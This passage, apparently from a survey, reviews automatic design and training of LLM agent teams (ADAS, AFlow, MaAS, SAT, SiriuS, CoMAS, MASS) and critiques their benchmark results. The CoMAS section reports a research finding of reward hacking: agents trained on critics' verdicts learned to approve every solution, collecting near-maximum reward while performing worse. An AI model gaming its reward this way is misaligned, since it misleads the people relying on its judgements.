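Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced the name ADAS for this kind of research, along with a method called Meta Agent Search. A model reads an archive of earlier designs with their scores, describes a new idea and writes the code for it. It reviews the design twice to make sure that it is new, and gets up to five attempts to repair code that crashes. The new design then joins the archive with its score, whether it is good or bad. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) sets out the loop that several methods of this kind share. In the notation used so far, it is

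h = φ(H), A_new ~ Π(h), s = score(A_new),

where H is the archive, φ the rule for choosing which parts of it the model reads, and Π the model that writes the new team.

With GPT-4 designing teams that ran on GPT-3.5, 30 rounds of search raised the score on a reading test to 79.4, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-made design and 69.1 for the prompt optimiser OPRO. On maths problems in several languages, the search reached 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-made design, a debate. On science questions the lead was only 3 points, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had too little knowledge of science for a better arrangement to help. The search rewarded only performance, so it didn't penalise designs for making more model calls.

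Some designs also worked well on benchmarks that weren't used in the search. The best one from the maths search scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for debate. The progress Hu and colleagues report on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, is less reliable. They tested every design on the same 60 test puzzles, so the best of the 25 scores will be partly luck.

### AFlow's tree search

A model that has to read every earlier design may struggle to work out which changes helped. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes several of MetaGPT's creators, therefore changes what the model reads. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a complete pipeline, and each branch is one change to it.

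The pipelines are Python programs. AFlow fixes the model, its temperature (how random its output is) and the output format, so the search can change only the prompts and the code that connects the steps. It also has ready-made building blocks, called operators, that can write an answer, review and revise it, choose among several answers, write and run a program, or test code. A general-purpose operator accepts any prompt.

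The search works as follows:

1. **Start.** Set aside 20% of the tasks for development. Run an almost empty pipeline on them five times and keep the tasks whose scores vary most, since tasks that it always solves or always fails say little about small changes.
2. **Selection.** Choose a pipeline to build on from the three best so far and the starting one.
3. **Expansion.** Show a model that pipeline, every change already tried on it, whether each change helped, and examples of wrong answers. Ask for one change to the code or a prompt.
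4. **Evaluation.** Run the new pipeline five times on the development tasks and average the scores.
5. **Passing experience back.** Store the change and its result with the pipeline it came from, so that the designer will see them if the search returns there.
6. **Repeat.** Stop after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best three haven't improved for five rounds.

The chance of selecting pipeline i, with score s_i, is

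P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max)),

where n is the number of candidates and s_max the best score. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favours high scores. The main text of the paper sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4, but the appendix has the two values the other way round.

In a search on hard maths problems, the best three pipelines after 14 rounds scored 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for the starting pipeline. If the selection formula uses percentage points and the parameter values in the main text, their chances of being selected are 43%, 27%, 22% and 8%. If it uses fractions such as 0.551, all four chances are close to 25%, so the scores have little effect on selection. Anyone who reimplements the formula should check which scale it uses.

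In the log of this search, the designer raised the score from 48.7% to 52.4% by adding a step that writes and runs Python. Choosing among several solutions brought it to 52.8%, and a more detailed written solution brought it to 55.1%. The designer later went back to the starting pipeline and chose among several solutions without running any code, which lowered the score to 43.4%. At least three other attempts scored zero, presumably because the code crashed.

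The log also shows how noisy the process is. Starting from the same pipeline, the designer proposed choosing among several solutions on three occasions, in almost the same words, and the results were 47.2%, 52.4% and 52.8%. The scores are consistent with a development set of 119 problems, so the difference between 52.4% and 52.8% is less than half a problem per run. Five runs reduce the effect of randomness in the answers, but they don't make the 119 problems more representative of other problems.

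*HierFlow* (2026) splits the search into two levels. The upper level divides the task into subtasks, and the lower level runs a small tree search to find a good pipeline for each one. Each search therefore covers fewer options.

### Where AFlow's gains came from

Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed the pipelines and GPT-4o mini ran them. These were the results on the test tasks:

| Benchmark | Vote over five answers | ADAS | AFlow |
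|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

The paper reports relative gains for AFlow of 5.7% over manual designs and 19.5% over ADAS. In absolute terms, AFlow scored 4.3 points higher than voting and 13.1 points higher than ADAS. ADAS did worse in these tests than a single direct answer, which averaged 72.8.

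MBPP and MATH account for 60% of AFlow's lead over voting, and the winning pipeline ran code on both. The MBPP pipeline writes three programs, picks one, tests it and repairs it if it fails. MBPP has no separate public tests, so Zhang, Xiang and colleagues let the pipeline use the first test case of each problem, which was not used in voting. The gains are real for a developer who has tests, but they don't show that a better arrangement of agents produced them.

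Formatting the answers also helped. The HotpotQA pipeline takes three answers, chooses one and cuts it down to a name or short phrase, which suits a score based on matching words. One maths pipeline ended up putting its final answer in a box, although the designer wasn't given the scoring rules. Such changes are useful if users want answers in that form.

AFlow's finished pipeline cost about 5 cents to run on the whole HumanEval test set, compared with 18 cents for the five-answer vote. A pipeline found with GPT-4o mini let DeepSeek-V2.5 match GPT-4o's direct answers at less than 5% of the cost. But a pipeline fitted to one model can work less well with another. The pipeline found with DeepSeek scored only 90.8% when run with GPT-4o mini, slightly below the vote.

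None of these costs includes the search. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search with the recommended settings. That search was for a different task, but at that price the savings from replacing GPT-4o on HumanEval would cover the search after roughly 9,500 problems.

### A different team for each question

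AFlow produces a single pipeline for all questions of a given kind, so an easy sum goes through the same steps as a hard proof. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, instead trained a controller that builds a pipeline for each question. Their method, MaAS, arranges the building blocks in layers. For each layer, the controller, a small neural network, scores the blocks by how well they suit the question and the blocks chosen in earlier layers. It then activates blocks from the highest score down until their combined score passes a threshold. One of the blocks ends the pipeline early, so an easy question may need only one model call.

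Training aims for the highest average of

U(G; q, a) − λC(G; q),

where U is how well pipeline G answers question q, given the correct answer a, and C is its cost in tokens. For each training question, the system samples K pipelines and weights each one by

m_k = p_k / Σ_j p_j − λ c_k / Σ_j c_j,

where p_k is the pipeline's probability of giving the right answer and c_k its cost. The controller learns to prefer pipelines with high weights, and written criticism improves the blocks themselves. Zhang, Niu and colleagues report that MaAS beat earlier hand-built and automatic teams by 0.5 to 11.8%, at 6 to 45% of their running costs.

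The formula has a weakness when the model is strong. If all four sampled pipelines answer correctly, each gets 0.25 from the first term, and only their costs differ. The controller then learns to reduce cost but learns nothing about which pipeline suits which question.

Inherit-MAS goes further and redesigns the team between attempts at a single task. Those changes don't carry over to the next task, but its way of saving computation would suit any pipeline search. The designer can remove agents that contributed nothing, but otherwise it normally makes one edit per round, to fix a fault that a judging model found. Software then checks the edited team for errors, such as two agents waiting for each other.

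Most of the new team is the same as the old one, so much of its work doesn't need repeating. If Δ is the set of agents that changed, the agents whose results might differ are

D = Δ ∪ {agents that receive something, directly or indirectly, from Δ}.

If only the extractor's prompt changes, the software can reuse the planner's output but has to run the extractor again. It has to rerun the calculator only if the calculator's input has changed. The software reuses a stored result only if the complete request matches, including the prompt, the inputs, the tools and the model settings. It never reuses the result of an action that changes something outside the team, such as sending an email.

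Wei and colleagues report that Inherit-MAS, with GPT-4o mini as the workers, completed 55.4% of the office tasks in WorkBench and beat three other methods that revise teams. Reusing results saved 29.1% of the workers' tokens but only 5.3% of all tokens, because designing and judging used most of the tokens. On HotpotQA, it saved 34.6% of the workers' tokens and 18.1% of all tokens.

### Six automatic methods against a vote

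Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues published the hardest test of these methods, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, in June 2026. They compared six automatic methods with self-consistency over five samples, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six were ADAS, AFlow, MaAS, DyLAN, MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra. DyLAN has agents with different roles answer in rounds and drops the less useful ones. MAS-Zero searches for a new design for every question, and MAS-Orchestra uses an orchestrator whose weights its developers trained.

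The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Lite), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and a set of financial problems that the researchers made for teams. With GPT-5, the scores were as follows, with those above the vote in bold:

| Method | GPQA | HLE maths | Software | Research | Made for teams |
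|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over five answers | 87.4% | 33.9% | 57.1% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| DyLAN | 82.3% | **35.5%** | 56.0% | 76.2% | **61.3%** |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8% | **38.2%** | 45.5% | 71.6% | 33.8% |
| ADAS | 85.2% | **34.6%** | 27.2% | 67.6% | 20.2% |
| AFlow | 84.1% | 32.7% | 39.1% | 75.8% | 56.9% |
| MaAS | 87.0% | **35.3%** | 32.7% | 81.6% | 54.5% |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5% | **37.6%** | 41.8% | 77.9% | **63.0%** |

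The automatic teams beat the vote in only seven of these 30 comparisons, and five of those wins were on HLE maths. They often cost far more. On GPQA, the vote cost $46, AFlow $275 and ADAS $832. Jwalapuram and colleagues report costs up to ten times as high, but a few ratios in their full results are higher. On the constructed task with GPT-4o, MAS-Zero cost 31 times as much as the vote and scored 9 points lower.

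Gemini gained more on HLE maths, where MaAS scored 34.5%, DyLAN 32.1% and MAS-Zero 29.5%, compared with 26.2% for the vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues infer that a complicated team can help a model only if the model is already capable. GPT-4o's results fit this, as none of the automatic methods improved on its vote on HLE maths. But MaAS had an extra building block on this benchmark that writes and runs programs, and with Gemini it cost almost the same as the vote. Its gain of 14 questions out of 168, in a single run, may therefore have come from the tool.

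The full results contain another exception to the claim that voting wins consistently. On GPQA, DyLAN beat the vote by about 4 points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini, and it was cheaper both times. DyLAN lost by 5 points with GPT-5, and with 166 questions a 4-point difference could be chance, but the two wins are still a reason to be careful with the claim.

The comparison also favours the vote in some ways. For self-consistency, the results table gives the best score observed across the different methods' set-ups, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The searches usually had just 32 development questions. At 85% accuracy, chance alone moves a score on that many questions by about 6 points, more than most differences between designs. ADAS also got fewer rounds than usual in several of the more expensive tests.

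AFlow was at a particular disadvantage because Jwalapuram and colleagues gave it only three of its building blocks: a general prompt, a reasoned answer and a way to combine answers. It had no block for running programs or testing code, so its search couldn't find the kind of pipeline that had produced its biggest gains in 2024.

The costs include both the search and the test. With its default settings, AFlow can make 3,200 team runs on development questions before a test of 166 questions. Including the search is fair for someone with a few hundred questions, but for a company with a million, the search would add very little to the cost per question. For MAS-Zero, including it is fair however many questions there are, because the system searches again for each one.

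These points make the audit weaker evidence against pipeline search in general, but it is still good evidence that a developer who runs one of these methods with its default settings would probably do better with a vote.

### What the searches had built

Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined the designs of 14 final AFlow pipelines. Seven ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency, a method from 2022, with fewer samples. That design isn't very surprising given AFlow's three building blocks. Four of the seven scored lower than the ordinary five-sample vote. Such a pipeline costs about as much per question as the vote, so the developer has mainly paid for a search that found an existing method.

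On GPQA, ADAS's development scores often peaked early and then fell. Designs that included voting scored 1.3 points above the average. On the synthetic task, GPT-5 got 48.5% with a single chain of reasoning, while the design from ADAS got 20.2%. A developer could have avoided using the weaker design by testing it against a plain prompt first.

DyLAN's agents agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they rarely had anything to discuss. Giving them expert roles didn't help either. A team of four general assistants scored 54.4% and one with a physicist, a chemist and a biologist scored 53.4%, which agrees with the earlier findings on expert personas.

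MAS-Zero tries four simple methods, then makes five rounds of new designs, and a model picks the final answer from all the results. With GPT-4o, the model picked the first answer, which came from a single chain of reasoning, in over 45% of cases. It picked an answer from the five search rounds in less than 15% of cases, although those rounds used a lot of computation.

The weakness in MaAS's training formula showed up with GPT-5. On the research task, 74% of the blocks MaAS activated were plain direct calls, and on GPQA it spread its choices fairly evenly, as an untrained controller would. MaAS scored lower on the research task than GPT-5 did with either one chain of reasoning (83.3%) or the vote (83.9%), even though choosing direct calls could be sensible when the vote adds so little.

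### A team built by experts

The constructed task is a larger version of the investor problem. Each of the 588 test problems contains 30 days of prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. Each investor also has one unfinished trade, such as shares sold but not yet bought. The system must determine which investor could have been the first, or last, to complete their unfinished trade and reach a given profit. To do this, it has to find the trades, calculate each investor's profit so far, work out the price each one needs, look for days with such a price, and compare the investors.

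Jwalapuram and colleagues built a team for this by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and comparison rules. For each investor, an extractor then finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator works out the required price from those figures alone. Ordinary Python code runs the investors in parallel, passes the results along and picks the winner. These are the accuracies and total costs:

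| Model | Vote over five answers | Expert-built team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 22.6% ($245) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 96.5% ($555) |

A jump from 57.0% to 96.5% for 16% more money is far too large to be chance. It shows that the task suited a team and that the automatic methods missed a very good design. Three automatic results on this task were significantly better than the vote, but by much less. DyLAN gained 6.6 points with GPT-OSS at five times the cost and 4.3 points with GPT-5 at 2.5 times the cost. MAS-Orchestra gained 6.0 points with GPT-5 at 1.9 times the cost. GPT-4o made so many mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic that even the expert design hardly helped.

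It is less clear that the gain came from having several agents. The experts knew how the problems were constructed, wrote the right procedure into the team and had a program make the final comparison, while the vote had none of these advantages. A single agent that follows the same steps, investor by investor, with the same Python code might do nearly as well. The problems average only about 4,300 tokens, so GPT-5 could easily read each one in full. Without a test of such an agent, the result is stronger evidence for knowing the procedure than for dividing it among agents.

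Either way, if people know the steps of a task, developers should first write them down and use code for the predictable ones. A search can then start from that pipeline instead of an empty one.

### Teams that learn how to talk

Three months after the audit, *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reported a much better result for teams. Its system, SAT, learns rules for a conversation, such as who takes part, in what order, in what role, and when to check a claim. It doesn't search for a way to divide the task into parts.

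A strategy is a list of phases with a shared instruction and a lasting role for each agent. Each phase is

s_k = (A_k, r_k, f_k, π_k, ρ_k),

where A_k is the set of agents who take part, r_k the number of rounds and f_k whether the others get a summary afterwards. The last two terms are the instructions for the whole group and for each agent. In one learned strategy, the agents first propose different ways to solve the problem, then each pursues a different one, and finally they compare the results. The strategy is the same for every problem, but the agents choose the methods to suit it.

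The maths team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It started from an ordinary debate and learned from 15 competition problems. For each problem, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed up to three new strategies in each of six rounds. When a strategy solved its problem, the team tried it on five other problems. A separate copy of o3-mini rejected strategies that contained facts about a particular problem. The system then chose up to ten strategies that complemented one another and kept them fixed.

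On a new problem, the team runs every strategy and writes down a solution after each. One member then looks for specific errors in the solutions and selects an answer. This takes a lot of computation, since the ten maths strategies include 68 turns of discussion per problem, not counting the written solutions and the final choice.

Pappu and colleagues therefore included a compute-matched comparison in which the strongest member plays every role by itself, with about the same total budget. A second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, learned from 25 science questions. These are the averages over five maths and physics benchmarks for the first team, and over three benchmarks of knowledge and logic for the second:

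| System | Maths and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Vote over ten answers from one model | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| Learned strategies, three copies of one model | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| Learned strategies, one model in every role, matched budget | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Learned strategies, three different models | 66.7% | 72.8% |

The maths team's 8-point lead over the matched single model is substantial but uneven. The lead was 17.5 points on the 2025 AIME competition and 2.7 points on the 2026 one, and the two systems tied on a harder competition. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest lead is worth about five problems. The lead was less than a point in knowledge and logic.

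Pappu and colleagues also compared the team with a perfect selector, which counts a problem as solved if any member gets it right alone. The selector scored 59.0% in maths and physics, less than the team. They conclude that the conversation produced solutions no member had found. In one example, o3-mini found the right method but counted five prime factors instead of six. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked it, and the team gave the right answer, 3,840, which no member had given at first.

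The example shows real cooperation, but the selector is weaker than it sounds because it chooses from one attempt per member, while the team makes ten full attempts. If three models each solve a problem 30% of the time, independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 66% with one attempt each and over 99.9% with ten attempts each, without any conversation.

### When a team can recognise a good answer

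On knowledge and logic problems, the team's ten solutions included a right one 87.9% of the time, but the team chose the right answer only 72.8% of the time. On four-option science questions, the ten solutions included the right option 94% of the time. Ten random guesses would include it just as often, so its presence means little there, and the difficulty is in recognising it.

Pappu and colleagues measured this by asking ten outside models to judge which of two solutions from the team, one correct and one incorrect, was better. The team tended to gain more over its best member on benchmarks where the judges were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks. The judges were right 68.7% of the time on AIME 2026, where the team gained 29 points, and 42.3% of the time on physics questions, where it gained 6.

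The idea is plausible, since a correction is only useful if the other agents accept it for good reasons. But the measurement is rough, because the judges were mostly small or old models, and on six of the eight benchmarks they were right 52 to 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Part of the pattern may also be that hard benchmarks leave more room to improve. This explanation fits almost as well, since ranking the benchmarks by how badly the best member did alone gives a correlation of 0.76 with the gains.

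### Whether the two results conflict

The audit and the SAT experiments mostly tested different things, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict on whether automatic design beats a single model. In the audit, every agent in a team ran on the same model. The closest condition in the SAT study is the team with three copies of o3-mini, which scored 56.0%, compared with 55.4% for a vote over ten answers and 58.7% for the single model with a matched budget. In both studies, learned arrangements did little for copies of one model in maths.

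Replacing the copies with three different models added 10.7 points, and one of the learned strategies suggests how. DeepSeek sometimes found cases that the others missed but also made more errors, so the strategy lets it contribute and then has the other two check its work without it. Copies of one model have fewer differences to use, and as the voting experiments showed, they tend to repeat each other's mistakes. The three-model debate from which the learning began scored only 54.1%, so using different models was not enough by itself.

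The tasks and models differ too. Pappu and colleagues deliberately used older models because stronger ones already solve most of the problems in several of their benchmarks. Jwalapuram and colleagues saw the most consistent gains on HLE maths, where even GPT-5 got only a third of the questions right. On GPQA, where models do better, neither study found much benefit. SAT scored 80.0% there, compared with 79.0% for the matched single model. Both studies fit Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when one agent already does well.

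Third, the methods searched for different things. The audit's version of AFlow could combine three blocks and had to choose one final pipeline. SAT's designer could change roles and instructions freely after reading full transcripts, and it kept ten strategies that succeeded on different problems. GEPA similarly keeps prompts with different strengths, but SAT has to run all ten strategies on every new problem.

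When all the agents in a team run on the same model, these results favour starting with a vote or a hand-written procedure and searching for a better pipeline only if neither is good enough. A developer with several models of similar strength has more reason to try a learned conversation on hard problems whose steps can be checked. Using a strong model in every role may be unnecessary. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding teams beat single agents but cost much more, and that a team with a good division of compute did nearly as well as one made up entirely of strong models, at 70% lower cost.

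SAT still lacks a comparison in which the three models answer each problem many times without exchanging messages, on the same total budget, and the same judge chooses among their written solutions. If that came close to 66.7%, a developer could skip the learned conversations and sample from more than one model instead.

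## Training on the team's runs and letting the model choose how to improve

A team's run records can also serve as data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a set of examples. Unlike editing prompts, tools and pipelines, fine-tuning changes the agents' weights, so an agent responds differently even if its prompt stays the same.

### Learning from successful runs

Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *SiriuS*, fine-tune each agent on runs in which the team got the right answer. Their method, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, works in rounds:

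1. The team attempts training questions with known answers. When the final answer is right, the software stores every agent's input and output in a library.
2. When the answer is wrong, an extra agent that has the correct answer comments on an agent's output, and the agent tries again. A model then rewrites the new output as a direct solution that doesn't mention the comments. The run continues from there, and it joins the library if the final answer is now right.
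3. Each agent's model trains on that agent's own entries in the library.

In the investor task, the extra agent might comment that Ben didn't own any shares on 2 March. The extractor would then correct its list, and the calculator would give Ana as the answer. The extractor's model would train on the corrected list, without anyone having to write a rule about dates.

The physics and chemistry teams had a subject expert, a mathematician and a summariser. The team for medical questions had one agent to analyse the text and another to answer. These are the results with GPT-4o mini:

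| System | Physics | Chemistry | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 39.3% | 41.5% | 67.4% |
| One agent, fine-tuned on its own right answers | 42.1% | 47.7% | 69.2% |
| Team with fixed prompts | 42.1% | 49.2% | 70.6% |
| Team with prompts improved by TextGrad | 43.0% | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| SiriuS | 46.7% | 60.0% | 73.4% |

Zhao and colleagues report relative gains of 2.86% to 21.88% over the best other method. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 107 physics and 65 chemistry questions. If those were the sizes, the smallest gain, with GPT-3.5 in physics, is one question (36 right instead of 35), and the largest is seven (39 instead of 32). SiriuS came first in all six combinations of model and subject, which is better evidence than any single gain.

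Training a separate model for each role also helped. When a single model was trained on the examples for both medical roles, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 points with GPT-4o mini. Including the repaired failures in the training data added only about one point, or four to six questions out of 500. A further round of training added 0.8 and 0.2 points, respectively.

The library has the same weakness as MIPRO's worked examples. If a run reaches the right answer despite a misread figure, the extractor's model trains on the misreading.

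### Rewards from other agents

SiriuS needs correct answers, which many tasks don't have. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, replace them with scores that the agents give one another. One agent proposes a solution, a second looks for mistakes in it, and a third reads both and gives a score of 1, 2 or 3. A 3 means that the solution is right and the criticism unhelpful, and a 1 means that the criticism found a fatal mistake. The rewards are

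solver's reward = (score − 1)/2, critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward.

The scoring agent gets no reward, or −1 if the software can't read its score. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The software picks an agent at random for each step, so every agent learns to solve, criticise and score.

Xue and colleagues trained four copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 questions in maths, coding and science. They then tested the trained model alone and in teams. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the scores are as follows, with a method called MAPoRL that had access to correct answers for comparison:

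| How the model was used | Untrained | MAPoRL | CoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 54.2% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| Vote | 56.9% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Debate | 56.5% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| AutoGen conversation | 33.5% | 34.9% | 43.3% |

Training without correct answers did at least as well as training with them, which is impressive, but most of the gains are small. The largest gain Xue and colleagues reported, 19.8 points, came from the AutoGen conversation on grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 72.4%. A single untrained agent got 84.0%, so a developer would have gained more by replacing the conversation with one agent than by training it.

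The opposed rewards matter a great deal. When Xue and colleagues removed the scoring step and let the critics' verdicts set the rewards directly, the agents learned to approve every solution. They all received nearly the maximum reward, but the model ended up worse than before training. With the full method, the average reward stayed near 0.5, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of stable training. But the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so their average has to be 0.5 even if the judgements are bad. Finding out whether the judgements are good requires tests with known answers.

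Training with a single agent slightly lowered the scores for voting and debate, while training with four raised them by about two points. In a test, pairing a Qwen model with a Llama model worked better than pairing two copies of Qwen. This fits the earlier result that learned conversations helped three different models more than three copies of the same model.

### Alternating between the pipeline and the weights

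Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS) combines pipeline search with fine-tuning. It is unrelated to Multi-Agent System Search, which is also abbreviated MASS. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) have one model do the tasks, judge the results and redesign the pipeline. They wanted a method for open-ended research, where there may be no answer key and no better judge.

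A pipeline here is a text added to the orchestrator's task prompt:

w = {h, (r_1, u_1, c_1), …, (r_m, u_m, c_m)}.

It gives the order of calls, h, and for each subagent j a role r_j, instructions u_j and a "contract" c_j that lists what the subagent must return. For the investor team's extractor, the contract could require a labelled purchase date. One cycle has two stages:

1. **Search.** For each training task, the model runs a pipeline and compares the resulting files with the best so far. If it prefers the new files, their pipeline becomes the one to beat. Either way, it uses the written comparison to propose the next pipeline, with instructions to concentrate on h and the contracts.
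2. **Training.** The team runs the best pipeline for each task 18 times. The model compares the results in pairs, and a statistical method turns its preferences into a ranking. The top 15 runs become training data and the next one helps to choose when to stop training. The software removes the pipeline from the orchestrator's prompt, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being told how.

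The trained model then takes over all three jobs for the next cycle. Unlike in SiriuS, the orchestrator and the subagents share one set of weights.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5.5 wrote 12 research tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics, and the first cycle used 119 runs from eight of them for training. Fine-tuning took about 19 hours on six H100 GPUs, not counting the search or the time spent producing the runs.

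### What two cycles changed

On six public benchmarks, Lee and colleagues gave each version of the model the task with no pipeline:

| Benchmark | Original | After one cycle | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (research programming) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (machine-learning papers, out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects, out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
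| DSBench (data modelling, out of 1) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The abstract reports 1.2 to 1.6 times the performance per output token on the first four benchmarks in the table. This ratio can rise because the score improves or because the model writes less. On DSBench the score rose by only 2%, so most of the ratio's increase there must come from shorter output.

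On MLR-Bench, the model mainly got better at finishing papers. It delivered one in 31 of 60 attempts before training and in 50 after two cycles, and a missing paper scores zero. The average score of delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though these averages cover different sets of tasks. AstaBench shows the same pattern. Finishing more often is useful, but it isn't the same as doing better research. The model never called a subagent in the MLR-Bench runs, so the improvement there didn't come from teamwork.

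Both coding scores fell, by 2.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 on SWE-bench. These drops are about as large as the variation between trials, so they could be due to chance. But neither score recovered in the second cycle, and someone who mainly wants a coding agent would have no reason to adopt the trained model.

The gain in judging is larger. Lee and colleagues compared the model's preferences with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, though none of the training examples were about judging. Lee and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures agreement with two stronger models, which may share mistakes that a human expert would notice.

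The same two models judged the three private tasks that Lee and colleagues had kept out of training. They preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 53.9% of verdicts after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The first figure exceeds 50% only because of the robotics task, where the trained model won 68.3% of verdicts, compared with 48.3% in finance and 45.0% in pharmacy. With one task per subject, we can't tell how far the larger gain after two cycles would extend to other research.

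Lee and colleagues also argue that team runs make better training data than single-agent runs. A model trained on team runs won 68.3% of verdicts against the original, compared with 64.0% for one trained on more tokens from single-agent runs. But four of the five tasks in that comparison were training tasks, and the team runs came from a wider range of tasks. On the only task outside the training set, the team-trained model won 48.3% of verdicts, the same as a model trained on a smaller set of single-agent runs.

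### What to store in weights and what in text

Weights can hold far more than a prompt. The training runs in the first cycle gave the model 17.2 million tokens to learn from, while SkillOpt's finished instruction documents are at most about 2,000 tokens long. Training also suits skills that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising which of two dates in a badly scanned record is the purchase date. A trained agent also doesn't have to reread the lesson on every task.

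The model learned, among other things, to delegate more often. On 11 private tasks, the original model had a tool for handing work to a subagent but did so successfully in only 1 of 110 runs. After one cycle it did so in 48 runs, and after two in 87.

But written instructions can produce a habit too. Lee and colleagues gave the original model and the once-trained model the same general instructions to choose several specialists, delegate to them and check their work. The trained model's share of verdicts was 53.5%, compared with 62.4% when neither model had the instructions. So about a page of instructions closed most of the gap that the first cycle of training had opened. Lee and colleagues didn't report this test for the second cycle.

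Lessons stored in a model's weights are harder to inspect than lessons written in a prompt. If a prompt contains "always use the order date", a developer can find the sentence and delete it. If the extractor's model learned the same rule from runs where it happened to work, the developer sees only wrong dates, and has to find those runs and train again without them. Learning even a correct rule can also make the model worse at something unrelated, which may have happened here, judging by the coding scores.

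They are also tied to one model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improving a model's internal capabilities from improving an agent through its tools, memory and feedback. When a better model comes out, improvements to the agent can often be carried over to it, as GEPA's prompts were. Improvements to the model's internal capabilities require new training, which is possible with a closed model only if the provider offers fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for the models in SiriuS. The stored runs are still available, but runs from an old model may be poor examples for a better one.

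For the investor team, the rule about purchase dates fits in one sentence of the extractor's prompt, and training would be worth considering only if the records varied too much for written rules to cover.

### Letting the optimiser choose the procedure

SiriuS, Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, SkillOpt and GEPA all follow steps that people wrote. SkillOpt makes small edits in fixed stages, and GEPA evolves a pool of candidates. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (August 2026), Xue and Yang tested whether a strong model still needs predefined steps. Their alternative, Open-Ended Optimization, lets the optimiser decide at each turn whether to inspect evidence, run the agent on a task, revise the instructions, select an earlier version or stop.

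Xue and Yang kept the rest of the problem the same for all three methods, including the objective, the starting document, the agent's model, the permitted data and operations, the token budget and the scoring. The software also prevented the optimiser from accessing the final test tasks. All three methods improved one skill document for one agent, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could manage a whole team's prompts, tools and pipeline in this way.

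GPT-5.5 was the optimiser throughout, and either GPT-5.5 or the small Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks:

| Benchmark and model | Start | SkillOpt | GEPA | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, Qwen | 66.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Spreadsheets, Qwen | 21.1% | 19.6% | – | 24.6% |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.5 | 39.6% | 76.1% | – | 76.1% |
| OfficeQA, Qwen | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 30.8% |
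| OfficeQA, GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 70.3% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| LiveMath, Qwen | 30.6% | 61.3% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| LiveMath, GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 50.0% | 40.3% | 68.5% |

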